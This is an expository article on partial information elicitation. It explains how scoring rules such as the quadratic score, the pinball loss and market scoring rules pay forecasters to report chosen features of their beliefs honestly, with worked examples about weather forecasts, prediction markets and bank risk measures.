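# Partial information elicitation: paying for honest answers to part of a question

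## What is partial elicitation, and how can payment reward honesty?

Partial information elicitation is the problem of paying someone so that they honestly report part of what they know. A principal wants to learn something from an agent but cannot directly check whether the agent is telling the truth. She can promise a payment that depends on what the agent says and on what happens afterwards. The theory covers which questions have a payment that makes honesty most profitable for the agent, and what else the principal must ask when no such payment exists. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have all worked on the problem, though not always together. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, complained that mechanism design (the study of rules under which self-interested people act as the designer wants) had developed almost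 independently of the statistical work on forecasts, even though the two fields were proving much the same theorems.

A farmer pays a forecaster to report the chance of rain tomorrow. The forecaster also has views on how many millimetres will fall, at what hour, and how likely a storm is. Together these make up his belief, which in this literature means a probability distribution over whatever is still unknown. The farmer asks for only one number from that distribution. If his report is 0.7, she learns that he thinks rain is likelier than not, but not whether he expects drizzle or a flood. The elicitation is partial because many different beliefs would lead an honest forecaster to the same report.

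A forecaster paid a flat fee loses nothing by making up his number. One day's weather can't show that he did, because a dry day is compatible with an honest forecast of a 0.7 chance of rain. Zohar and Rosenschein (2006), in *Mechanisms for Partial Information Elicitation*, describe the same problem in the stock market, where a novice's guesses about tomorrow may beat those of the best-informed professional by pure chance.

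### Why ask for less than everything

The simplest reason to ask for only partial information is that a complete answer can take a lot of work. A forecaster covering every combination of ten rainfall bands and ten wind-speed bands would have to state ninety-nine probabilities (the hundredth follows from the rest). Frongillo and Kash ask why anyone would demand the entire distribution of tomorrow's rainfall when the only decision is whether to carry an umbrella. In some problems, a complete answer is impossible. Stating a value for every possible share of a divisible good, such as water, would require an infinitely long list. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, argue that in laboratory experiments, reporting a whole belief burdens subjects once there are more than a few possibilities, and that asking directly for the one number of interest could save time and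 make the answers less noisy.

The agent may also be unwilling to share everything it knows. In Zohar and Rosenschein's setting, the information is for sale, and the seller may want to withhold some of it for privacy or to sell to another customer. The buyer, meanwhile, does not want to pay for information she doesn't need.

In other cases, the principal wants to hear everything but can check only some of it. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, describe a regulator who asks a drug company what fraction of the population a new drug helps. The company has run its own trials but could have falsified the results. The regulator will never observe the true fraction and can check the answer only against her own trial, perhaps on a single patient. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, describes a firm that hires a consultant to predict a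 new product's long-run profitability. Profitability will not be known for years and the consultant wants to be paid sooner, so the firm has to base his pay on early sales, growth or customer satisfaction, which are noisy signs of profitability.

### The quadratic score, step by step

A scoring rule is a payment that depends on the report and on what the principal later observes. The most familiar one goes back to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way of scoring weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, tell the history. Let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and let r be the forecaster's report. The farmer pays

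1 − (r − x)².

She takes the distance between the report and what happened, squares it, and subtracts the result from 1. (Statisticians often drop the 1 and treat the squared distance as a penalty, which changes nothing about the incentives.)

Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If he says so and it rains, the distance is 0.3, its square is 0.09, and he receives 0.91. If it stays dry, the distance is 0.7, its square is 0.49, and he receives 0.51. By his own lights rain has probability 0.7, so he expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Now suppose he exaggerates and says 0.9. Rain would bring him 0.99, which is better than before, but a dry day would bring only 0.19, and his expectation falls to 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75. Caution does not help him either:

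| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment with belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Nothing hangs on the number 0.7. If p is the forecaster's belief that it will rain, his expected payment is p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²], and multiplying out gives

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

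The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals p and negative otherwise. The term p(1 − p) measures how unsure he is, and his report does not affect it. Misreporting by 0.2 costs him 0.04 in expectation, misreporting by 0.1 costs 0.01, and misreporting by 0.01 costs 0.0001. Any error therefore lowers his expected payment, but the incentive is very weak near the truth, and a principal who wants a strong one has to multiply all the payments by a large number.

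The payment rewards honesty because it squares the distance. Suppose the farmer instead paid 1 minus the plain distance, so that the forecaster received r if it rained and 1 − r if it did not. With belief 0.7, he would expect 0.3 + 0.4r. This increases with r, so he would announce certain rain and expect 0.70, whereas an honest report would give him an expected 0.58. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find a similar fault in a rule for forecasts of continuous quantities that pays the forecaster in proportion to the probability density he placed on the value that occurred. That rule encourages him to put too much probability on the values he thinks most likely.

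The quadratic score also handles some quantities that are not yes-or-no. Let x be tomorrow's rainfall in centimetres and r the amount the forecaster says he expects. Under his belief, the expected squared distance between r and x is the variance of x plus the square of the gap between r and the mean of x. He can affect only the gap, so he does best to report his mean. The farmer then learns nothing about the spread around that mean, although she saw the full reading on the gauge. Frongillo and Kash trace the study of such partial questions to a 1971 paper by Leonard Savage on eliciting expected values.

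### Strict propriety and convex functions

A scoring rule is proper if no report gives the agent a higher expected payment than his true belief does, and strictly proper if every other report gives him a lower one. Strictness matters because a flat fee is also proper, but it pays the same for every report and so gives the agent no reason to be honest. When a question asks about only part of the agent's belief, the honest answer must likewise have a strictly higher expected payment than any other answer. Information is elicitable if some payment rule achieves this.

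There are many strictly proper rules, and all of them come from convex functions, those whose graphs never bend downward. One can see why by holding the report fixed and varying the belief. Someone who always says 0.9 expects 0.19 if he is sure of a dry day and 0.99 if he is sure of rain, and for beliefs in between, his expected payment lies on the straight line joining those two points. Each possible report has its own line. An agent who picks the best report for his belief is picking the highest line at that point, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex. Frongillo and Kash build their general theory on this observation. Honesty is optimal when each report's line touches the upper edge at the belief that the report names. It is uniquely optimal when the edge is curved throughout, so that no line touches it twice.

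One can also start from the curve. Take any convex function G on the probabilities from 0 to 1, let G′(r) be its slope at r, and pay

G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens, and G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not.

These are the heights of the two ends of the line that touches the curve at r. With G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), the formulas reduce to 1 − (1 − r)² and 1 − r², the quadratic score again. With G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), they give the logarithmic score, which pays log r if it rains and log(1 − r) if it does not. That rule is also strictly proper, but it is much harsher at the extremes, because a forecaster who declares rain impossible loses an infinite amount if it rains.

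John McCarthy described this connection in 1956 and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it well beyond events with two outcomes. Apart from some technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it arises from a convex function in this way, and strictly proper exactly when the function is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretch. In *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, Waggoner (2021) later gave a careful proof that the construction still works when some scores are infinite, for finitely many outcomes.

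A partial question needs the straight stretches that spoil a rule for whole beliefs. If two beliefs share an honest answer, that answer must earn the agent the highest expected payment under both, so the function must be straight between them. Frongillo and Kash prove a general version of this. The result suggests that some features of a belief can't be elicited alone, because the beliefs that share an answer may not form a convex set.

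### Restricted answers and restricted checks

Elicitation can be partial for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Either the principal limits what the agent may say, or she can check only part of the world.

The farmer with the rain gauge limits what the forecaster may say. She will see the exact amount of rain and could in principle reward a statement about all of it, but her report space, the set of answers she allows, contains only single numbers between 0 and 1. In such cases, the agent cannot state his belief using the permitted answers, and the question is whether some payment still makes one of them the honest and strictly best answer.

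The drug regulator is in the opposite position. She would let the company report its entire belief about the fraction of patients whom the drug helps, but she will observe only one patient. Her verification variable, which is what she sees after the report and uses to set the payment, therefore takes only two values. One company might be certain that the drug helps exactly half of all patients, while another thinks it helps either everyone or no one, with equal probability. Both give a random patient a one-half chance of benefiting, so any payment that depends only on the report and that patient's outcome has the same expected value for both. As Azrieli and colleagues point out, no menu of such payments can reveal more than the company's estimate of the chance that the patient benefits. The quadratic score does reveal that estimate, which equals the mean of the company's belief about the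 fraction.

Azrieli and colleagues describe what a principal can learn in such a case with an information partition, which divides all possible beliefs into groups. The principal learns which group a belief is in, but not which belief it is within that group. In the example, the two companies fall into the same group. A partition can also describe restricted answers, with one group for each permitted report, and a single problem can have both restrictions. Zohar and Rosenschein study such a problem, in which the buyer can check the answer only through a related event and the seller also keeps a secret that bears on that event.

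### What the theory assumes

Most results in this field rest on a few assumptions about the agent and the timing of payment. One is that the agent is risk neutral, meaning he cares about the average payment and not how much it varies. This is a strong assumption. Suppose a forecaster's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, and he is paid by the quadratic score. If his belief is 0.7, he does best to report about 0.65, because moving his report towards one half raises his payment in the worse outcome. How far real people depart from risk neutrality has to be measured by experiment.

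The agent also has no stake in how the principal uses the report. Zohar and Rosenschein state explicitly that their seller's only interest in the information is the payment. If the forecaster also sold umbrellas, he would gain from a high report. Suppose raising the report from 0 to 1 were worth an extra 0.1 to him, with smaller increases worth proportionally less. His best report would then be 0.75 instead of 0.7. Multiplying the farmer's payments by ten would bring it down to 0.705, so larger payments reduce the distortion but don't eliminate it. It is just as important that the forecaster cannot influence the event, which is a safe assumption for rain but less safe for a student forecasting his own exam result.

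The farmer pays the forecaster after an observation that can be compared with the report. Otherwise, the payment could depend only on the report itself, and the forecaster would report whatever paid best. Zohar and Rosenschein add that the two parties meet only once, so reputation and the hope of future business cannot keep the forecaster honest.

This list leaves out whether the agent will bother to find anything out and whether he will take part at all. Zohar and Rosenschein show that both can be dealt with after the incentives for honesty are in place, because multiplying every payment by the same positive number or subtracting a fixed amount doesn't change which report is best. Suppose the forecaster starts with a belief of 0.5 and could, by studying the charts, move to either 0.9 or 0.1. Under the quadratic score, this raises his expected payment from 0.75 to 0.91. If the study costs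 him 1, a gain of 0.16 is too small, but if the farmer multiplies every payment by ten, the gain becomes 1.6 and he does the work. She can then subtract a fixed amount, say 8, from every payment and still leave him a small profit from taking part.

However, he would now sometimes owe her money. If he reported 0.9 and the day was dry, he would receive 1.9 − 8 = −6.1. Xia rules this out by giving the agent limited liability, which means no payment can fall below zero. Under that restriction, the cost of good incentives becomes a serious, separate question.

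### Full revelation as the comparison

The standard approach in mechanism design is to ask people for everything they know. The revelation principle states that if any mechanism gives people the right incentives, so does one in which they reveal all their private information, because the designer can build into the rules whatever they would have done with it themselves. For beliefs, the argument is even simpler. A farmer who has the forecaster's entire honest belief can work out the chance of rain, the expected amount or anything else she likes, and a strictly proper rule can elicit that belief if she will observe everything it is about. Pęski and Stewart note that standard methods would deal with every question they study if the principal could ask for a full report. It is therefore natural to compare a partial question with the full one, and to ask what the principal loses by asking for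 less and whether people will still answer honestly.

Asking the full question is not always a solution. The drug regulator may ask for the company's whole belief, but she has no way to reward honesty about the part that her one patient cannot test, so the company may write whatever it likes there. The revelation principle also loses much of its appeal when information is the thing for sale, because the seller would have to hand over information for which he has not agreed a price. Zohar and Rosenschein argue that the seller would be unwise to accept this even if a trusted intermediary collected everything and passed on only what the buyer asked for, because the buyer's payments would reflect the extra information.

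## Can some events be asked about without the rest?

The farmer can ask about any finite list of events and leave out all the others, provided she will see whether each one happens. She applies the quadratic score to each event separately and pays the forecaster the total. Let r₁ to r_K be his answers about K events, and let x_k be 1 if event k happens and 0 if it does not. She pays

[1 − (r₁ − x₁)²] + [1 − (r₂ − x₂)²] + … + [1 − (r_K − x_K)²].

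If he gives event k probability p_k, he expects the sum of K terms of the form

1 − p_k(1 − p_k) − (r_k − p_k)².

Each answer appears in only one term, so a lie about one event cannot raise what he earns on another, and he does best by answering all of them honestly. This holds even if the events overlap or depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

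This formula uses only p₁ to p_K from the forecaster's belief. Two forecasters who agree on those numbers expect the same payment for any given report, even if they disagree about everything else. The farmer learns and pays for only the probabilities she asked for.

### A wet weekend

Suppose she asks about rain on Saturday and rain on Sunday, and he honestly answers 0.6 and 0.5. Many beliefs about the whole weekend fit these answers, including these three:

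| Belief | Rain on both days | Saturday only | Sunday only | Neither day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tends to persist | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The days are independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rain tends not to come twice | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

A forecaster with any of these beliefs expects 0.76 for Saturday and 0.75 for Sunday, or 1.51 in total. The chance of rain on both days is at most 0.5, because every weekend with two wet days has a wet Sunday. It is at least 0.1, because the two answers add up to 1.1 and only weekends with two wet days count towards both.

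If the farmer needs a tighter answer, she has to ask a third question, about the probability of rain on both days. The three answers together would determine the probabilities of all four outcomes. Doing the same for a ten-day forecast would take 1,023 answers instead of ten.

Adding up scores works because each one rewards honesty by itself. In *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents*, Frongillo (2013) describes a fictional supervisor of weather stations whose payments don't do this. She pays $50 times the probability that a stationmaster gave to what happened (rain or no rain), plus $30 if his rainfall forecast was within 0.1 inches. The first payment amounts to scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, so the stationmasters declare rain either certain or impossible. The second rewards naming the most likely narrow band of rainfall, which can be the band around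 zero even when rain is more likely than not, so they soon forecast a 100% chance of rain and zero inches of rainfall.

She then bases the bonus on the error as a fraction of the forecast, and the stationmasters report a zero chance of rain but almost two inches of rainfall. Every positive forecast now earns a bonus of zero on a dry day, so a stationmaster who thinks rain is unlikely can forecast the amount he would expect from a storm without reducing his dry-day bonus. When she uses squared distances for both questions instead, the stationmasters report their true chance of rain and their mean rainfall.

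Asking about only a few events also keeps the incentives strong. De Haan (2020) proved in *Eliciting belief distributions using a random two-level partitioning of the state space* that when a principal asks for a whole distribution, the quadratic score gives weaker incentives the more finely she divides the possibilities. If a forecaster gives each of two intervals probability 0.5 but reports 0.75 and 0.25, he loses 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. If he gives each of a hundred intervals probability 0.01 and misstates every one by half, he loses only 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025. De Haan suggests randomly choosing which groups of intervals to compare after the forecaster reports, and paying a fixed prize if the outcome falls in the group that was most likely according to the report. In his simulations this kept incentives strong with many intervals, although with only three the forecaster can misstate his belief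 somewhat without loss.

### Questions that count only if something happens

The farmer may care about Sunday's rain only if Saturday is wet. She can ask for the probability of rain on Sunday if it rains on Saturday, pay the quadratic score if Saturday turns out wet, and pay nothing if it is dry. Let b be the forecaster's probability of a wet Saturday and q his probability of a wet Sunday given a wet Saturday. If he reports r, he expects

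b × [1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²].

Reporting q is strictly best as long as b is above zero, but a misreport now lowers his expected payment by b(r − q)² instead of (r − q)². An error of 0.1 costs him 0.006 instead of 0.01 when b is 0.6, and 0.0001 when b is 0.01. If he is sure that Saturday will be dry, he expects no payment whatever he reports, so he has no financial reason to answer honestly.

Multiplying the payment by 1/b would restore the full incentive, but the farmer does not know b. If she used the forecaster's report of b, he would gain by understating it slightly, because a smaller b would mean a larger payment on a wet Saturday. This would be true even if she also scored that report. A multiple fixed in advance avoids this problem, but she would owe a lot if an unlikely condition occurred.

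The conditional answer doesn't reveal b. Someone who gives a wet Saturday 0.6 and two wet days 0.3 answers 0.5, and so does someone who gives them 0.2 and 0.1. But multiplying the conditional answer by the answer for Saturday gives the chance of rain on both days, which was missing from the weekend forecast. The three beliefs in the table lead to conditional answers of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, which multiplied by 0.6 give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. This assumes that the answer doesn't affect b, which is false when a principal uses a conditional forecast to decide whether to bring the condition about.

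### Infinitely many events

The farmer could draw one event at random after the report and pay the score for that event alone. This works even for an endless list of events. If she draws the first event with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, every event has some chance of being drawn, so every lie lowers the expected payment.

It fails for a family with one event for each number between 0 and 1. A lottery can give only countably many of these events (as many as one could put in an endless list) a positive chance, so the agent could lie about any one of the others without lowering his expected payment. Azrieli and colleagues note that a principal can elicit the probability of each event in such a family separately, but that in general no single mechanism, with or without a lottery, elicits them all at once. For the details, they cite *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers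 and Lambert, 2021), which is about how to pay someone to reveal both his present belief and what he expects to learn later.

In many large families of events, the probabilities of some events determine the rest. The farmer may want the chance that rainfall stays at or below x centimetres for every possible x. She needs to ask only about fractional values of x, which can be put in an endless list, because the probabilities at those thresholds determine all the others. Azrieli and colleagues use the same idea when they limit what the principal may observe to well-behaved spaces, in which a countable list of events identifies a whole distribution.

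### Markets on chosen events

A prediction market puts such questions to many people at once. It offers securities that each pay $1 if a stated event happens. A risk-neutral trader who thinks the event has probability 0.6 expects to profit by buying below 60 cents or selling above it, and his trades push the price towards 60 cents. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes prices and accepts trades, lets him trade even when nobody else wants to.

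*An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows how an automated market maker can offer any chosen set of securities, without one for every possible outcome. Ten horses can finish a race in about 3.6 million orders, too many to trade a separate security for each. The market maker keeps a list q of how many of each security it has sold and uses a cost function C to set prices. A trader who buys the bundle r pays C(q + r) − C(q), so the slope of C at q gives the current prices.

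The market must meet five conditions: splitting up a purchase does not change its cost, the cost function C always has a slope, buying a bundle never lowers its price, nobody can lock in a sure profit, and traders can move the prices to match any belief about the expected payoffs. These conditions force C to be convex. They also limit the possible prices to averages of the payoffs that the securities can have together.

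If the only securities are on rain on Saturday and rain on Sunday, any two prices between $0 and $1 are possible. Prices of 60 and 50 cents, like the forecaster's two answers, don't determine the chance of rain on both days. If the program adds a security on rain on both days, its price must lie between 10 and 50 cents at those prices. Suppose three separate market makers let it fall to 5 cents. A trader could sell one security on each day for $1.10 in total and buy the third for 5 cents, leaving him with $1.05. He would owe at most $1, because if it rained on both days he would pay out $2 and collect $1, so he would make at least 5 cents whatever the weather. A joint cost function prevents this. Abernethy and colleagues make a related objection to separate markets, that information from a trade in one does not automatically reach the others.

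One of their examples shows how much information a small set of securities can leave out. A satellite will fall to Earth at an unknown place, and three securities pay according to the three coordinates of its landing point. A trader who thinks it equally likely to land at the North Pole or the South Pole would move the prices to the values for the Earth's centre. A trader who thinks every point on the globe equally likely would move them to the same values, so nobody could tell from the prices which of the two beliefs the trader held.

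The principal also learns slightly less when people can trade only in whole units. If the program sells a security at 61 cents and buys it at 59, a trader whose belief lies between the two doesn't trade, and the principal learns only that the belief is in that range. She can narrow the gap by making each trade move the price less, but then people can buy more at a mistaken price. In the satellite market, halving the gap doubles her largest possible loss.

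### Combinations and conditional bets

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, turned the scoring rule into a market. Anyone may replace the current report, and whoever does receives the score of the new report and pays the score of the old one. Suppose the current report gives rain on Saturday a chance of 0.5, one trader moves it to 0.6 and another then moves it to 0.7. Under the quadratic score, if it rains, the first gains 0.09 and the second 0.07. If it stays dry, they lose 0.11 and 0.13. A trader cannot change the score of the report he replaces, so he does best to maximise the score of his own report, which means being honest. The principal pays only the difference between the last score and the first, however many people trade.

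Traders in this market may change the probability of any combination of the underlying events. With the logarithmic score, the principal's largest expected payment for all the combinations is no greater than for the underlying events separately, as Hanson (2007) showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. This removes one reason for asking about only some events, but another remains, because updating all the prices can take impractically long. Offering fewer securities may not help, since Abernethy and colleagues cite a proof that bets on which of two horses will finish ahead are computationally intractable to price under the logarithmic rule.

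The logarithmic score also suits conditional bets. Suppose the market starts from the independent belief in the table, and a trader thinks a wet Saturday would make rain on Sunday 80% likely instead of 50%. He raises the probability of two wet days from 0.3 to 0.48 and lowers the probability that only Saturday is wet from 0.3 to 0.12. He gains 0.47 if both days are wet, loses 0.92 if only Saturday is, and neither gains nor loses if Saturday is dry. The market's probability of a wet Saturday stays at 0.6. This works because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score for the weekend splits into a part for Saturday and a part for Sunday given Saturday.

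Suppose a trader makes a bet that has the same effect on Sunday's conditional probability and is also called off if Saturday is dry. Under a quadratic score for the four outcomes, this bet would lower the probability of a wet Saturday to about 0.55, even though the trader took no risk on Saturday. Hanson proves that with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule always avoids this.

*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a combinatorial market that ran from September 2011 to May 2013. It had about 300 users a month and about 100 claims on foreign events at a time. DAGGRE did not pay users for performance, so its record cannot show how well these incentives work with real money.

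### Traders who wait

A trader who can trade again later may have a reason to withhold information. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) point out that honest reporting is the best strategy in Hanson's market only for traders who ignore how a report affects their profits from later trades.

Suppose an event happens only if two fair coins both land heads. Ann has seen one coin and Bob the other. Ann may trade first, then Bob, then Ann again, under the quadratic score and starting from 0.25. A trader who moves the report from c to his true belief p expects to gain (p − c)². If Ann trades honestly on her first turn, she moves the report to 0.5 after heads or to 0 after tails, and expects to gain 0.0625 either way. Bob then knows both coins and moves the report to the truth, so she gains nothing on her second turn. If she always waits, Bob knows only his own coin,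 and he moves the report to 0.5 after heads or to 0 after tails. Half the time he has seen heads, and Ann can then move the report from 0.5 to the truth and gain 0.25. Waiting therefore earns her 0.125 on average, twice as much as trading at once.

Traders can gain by waiting here because each coin is more informative once the other is known. They do not gain by waiting when their evidence overlaps. Suppose rain has a chance of 0.5, and Ann and Bob each read an instrument that is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Whoever trades first expects to gain 0.09, and the other only about 0.04. *Gaming Prediction Markets* shows that when signals are independent once one knows whether the event happens, as these are, honest betting is the only equilibrium in a market with unlimited rounds. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no trader would gain by departing.

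For other kinds of signal, Chen and colleagues propose reducing the payments over time. In the coin example, Ann no longer gains by waiting once the payments in her second turn are less than half those in her first. Chen and colleagues show that with such discounting, the price in every equilibrium of the unlimited market converges to what it would be if all traders had pooled their information.

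## Which features of a belief can be asked for alone?

When the farmer asks how much rain to expect tomorrow, the forecaster can honestly give several different answers. Suppose he gives probability 0.4 to no rain, 0.3 to 1 centimetre, 0.2 to 2 centimetres and 0.1 to 10 centimetres. The mean of this belief is 1.7 centimetres. The median, where the accumulated probability first reaches one half, is 1 centimetre, and the most likely amount is zero. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that the farmer must either tell the forecaster in advance how she will score him, or name the feature she wants and use a score that fits it.

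Suppose she pays a fixed sum minus a penalty. The table shows the penalty he expects under three rules. The "lopsided" rule costs him 0.8 for each centimetre his report is too low and 0.2 for each centimetre it is too high.

| Report (cm) | Squared distance | Plain distance | Lopsided distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.10 | 1.70 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 8.70 | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| 1.7 | 8.21 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 8.30 | 1.90 | 0.86 |
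| 3 | 9.90 | 2.70 | 0.96 |

He does best to report the mean under the squared distance, the median under the plain distance and 2 centimetres under the lopsided one.

The plain distance leads to the median because, when the forecaster considers a small change to his report, only the chances of being too low or too high matter. If he raises his report from 0 towards 1 centimetre, he moves closer to the outcome with probability 0.6 and further away with probability 0.4, so he gains on average. Beyond 1 centimetre those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, so he stops. If the possible flood were 100 centimetres instead of 10, the mean would rise to 10.7 but the median would still be 1. This also explains why a forecaster paid by plain distance declared rain certain when he gave it a 0.7 chance. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the median of his belief is 1, so he honestly reported the median,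 which the farmer hadn't meant to ask for.

Statisticians call the lopsided penalty the pinball loss. It elicits a quantile, which is the amount that rainfall has a chosen probability of being at or below. Raising the report slightly cuts the forecaster's penalty by 0.8 per centimetre if rainfall turns out higher and adds 0.2 per centimetre if it doesn't. He expects to gain by raising his report as long as the chance of rainfall at or below it is less than 0.8. In this belief, that chance jumps from 0.7 to 0.9 at 2 centimetres, so he reports 2 centimetres. To elicit the quantile at any other probability τ, the farmer sets the two rates at τ and 1 − τ.

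Some beliefs have several medians. If a forecaster gives 0 and 1 centimetre a 50% chance each, every report between 0 and 1 has the same expected distance from the outcome, so the farmer must accept any of these reports as honest. But Frongillo and Kash show that an elicitable feature has a single value for almost every belief.

### A mismatched score

Gneiting ran a simulation to show what happens when the score does not fit the question. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew how the prices arose and always forecast the true mean. The "optimist" always said 5 and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error, with an average of 0.96 against 0.97. The optimist won on relative error, which divides the error by the forecast, with 0.87 against the statistician's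 0.97.

A fourth forecaster knew everything the statistician knew, but he also knew how each score worked and adjusted his forecasts to suit it. He scored 0.86 on absolute error and 0.75 on relative error, beating everyone else. On absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the actual price, his best tactic was to forecast a number just above zero. That measure is common in business, and 45% of respondents used it in a 2006 survey that Gneiting cites.

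### Why level sets must be convex

For some features, no payment fits. A short proof shows why. Let S(r, x) be the payment for report r when the outcome is x, and suppose that report t is strictly best under two beliefs, P and Q. Now take a forecaster who thinks P is right with probability λ and Q with probability 1 − λ. From a report r he expects

λ × (expected payment of r under P) + (1 − λ) × (expected payment of r under Q).

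Any report other than t makes both parts smaller, so t is also strictly best under the mixture. If the payment rewards honesty, t must therefore be the mixture's honest answer. This means the level set of t, which contains all beliefs with that answer, must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The proof uses nothing about S except that it depends only on the report and the outcome. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, credit this condition to Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis.

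The mean passes the test, because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the two means. The variance fails, as an example with three forecasters shows. One is sure of no rain and another is sure of 1 centimetre, so both have variance 0. The third thinks the two outcomes equally likely and has variance 0.25. Any payment that made "0" the best answer for the first two would also make it the best answer for the third, so no payment elicits the variance alone.

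The same two beliefs show that a measure of uncertainty can't be asked for alone if it is zero when the agent is sure of the outcome and positive when he isn't. Examples include the standard deviation and the Gini deviation, which depends on the expected gap between two independent draws from the belief. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) confirms that neither the Gini deviation nor the related Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, can be elicited from one observation.

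These results assume that the agent might hold any of a wide range of beliefs. If the farmer already knew that the forecaster's mean was m, his variance would be his mean for (x − m)², and she could elicit it with a squared distance. When she doesn't know the mean, she has to ask for more than the variance.

### Expected shortfall

The convexity test matters to bank regulators, who want banks to state how much they might lose. One common measure, value-at-risk, is a quantile of the loss, so a regulator can elicit it with the pinball loss. But value-at-risk doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that quantile might be. Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Gneiting pointed out that expected shortfall is not elicitable.

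For example, one bank is certain it will lose 5 million, so its expected shortfall is 5 million. Another believes it will lose 10 million with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Half of its worst 10% of cases are losses of 10 million and half are losses of nothing, so its expected shortfall is also 5 million. An even mixture of the two beliefs gives a loss of 10 million probability 0.025 and a loss of 5 million probability 0.5. The worst 10% of cases is then 2.5 percentage points at 10 million and 7.5 at 5 million, for an average of 6.25 million. A payment that elicited 5 million from both banks would also elicit 5 million from a bank with the mixed belief, whose expected shortfall is 6.25 million. Frongillo and Waggoner's *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* describes a later proof that regulators can elicit expected shortfall if they also ask for value-at-risk.

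A regulator who insists on a single number can instead use an expectile, which is the report that minimises a lopsided squared distance, just as a quantile minimises a lopsided plain distance. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the expectile of the rainfall belief is about 3.6 centimetres. Unlike the 0.8 quantile, it would rise if the possible flood became larger. Steinwart and colleagues proved that expectiles are the only elicitable measures of risk that are also coherent. Coherence requires, among other things, that the measured risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks, so a coherent measure doesn't penalise diversification.

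### Finding every payment that works

Osband's thesis also gave a way to find all the payments that elicit a given feature. It starts from how much more the forecaster expects to be paid if he raises his report slightly. If the payment is smooth, this expected gain must be zero at the honest answer, since otherwise he could expect to earn more by changing his report.

An identification function V(r, x) is a quantity whose expected value is zero exactly when r is the honest answer. For the mean, V is x − r. For the quantile at τ, V is τ if the outcome is above r and τ − 1 if it is not, provided the belief is smooth enough that no single amount has a positive probability. Under some regularity conditions, Osband's principle states that every payment eliciting the feature has a slope in r equal to V(r, x) times a weight w(r), which depends only on the report. Adding up these slopes from some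 starting point r₀ gives

S(r, x) = ∫ w(s)V(s, x) ds + κ(x), with s running from r₀ to r.

The last term can be any function of the outcome, since the forecaster can't influence it. The weight can't be negative, and it can't be zero over a whole range of reports, because he could then move his answer within that range without changing his payment.

For the mean, a constant weight of 2 and a starting point of 0 give 2xr − r², which equals x² − (r − x)². This is the squared distance again, apart from a term that depends only on x. With other weights, the farmer can reward accuracy more for some amounts of rain than for others. If she irrigates in dry weather and cares most about small amounts, she could set the weight at 20 for reports below 1 centimetre and at 2 above. A forecaster who misreports the mean by 0.1 would then lose 0.1 in expectation if the mean is 0.5, but only 0.01 if it is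 3.

All payments for the mean come from convex curves by the tangent construction described earlier for probabilities. Savage worked this out in 1971, and in Osband's terms the weight is the rate at which the curve's slope changes. For a quantile, the farmer may instead transform rainfall by any strictly increasing function and then apply the pinball loss. If rainfall is always positive, for example, the plain distance between the logarithms of report and outcome still elicits the median, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the amounts. But the squared distance between logarithms elicits the geometric mean rather than the ordinary mean, as Navas (2026) notes in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*.

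Payments that elicit the same feature can rank forecasters differently. Suppose the correct means for two days are 0.5 and 3 centimetres. Ann reports 0.6 and 3, and Bob reports 0.5 and 3.2. Under the squared distance, Ann's error lowers her expected payment by 0.01 and Bob's lowers his by 0.04, so Ann ranks first. Under the irrigation weights, the reductions are 0.1 for Ann and 0.04 for Bob, so Bob ranks first. Both payments reward honesty, but a principal who wants to compare imperfect forecasters must also decide which errors matter most to her.

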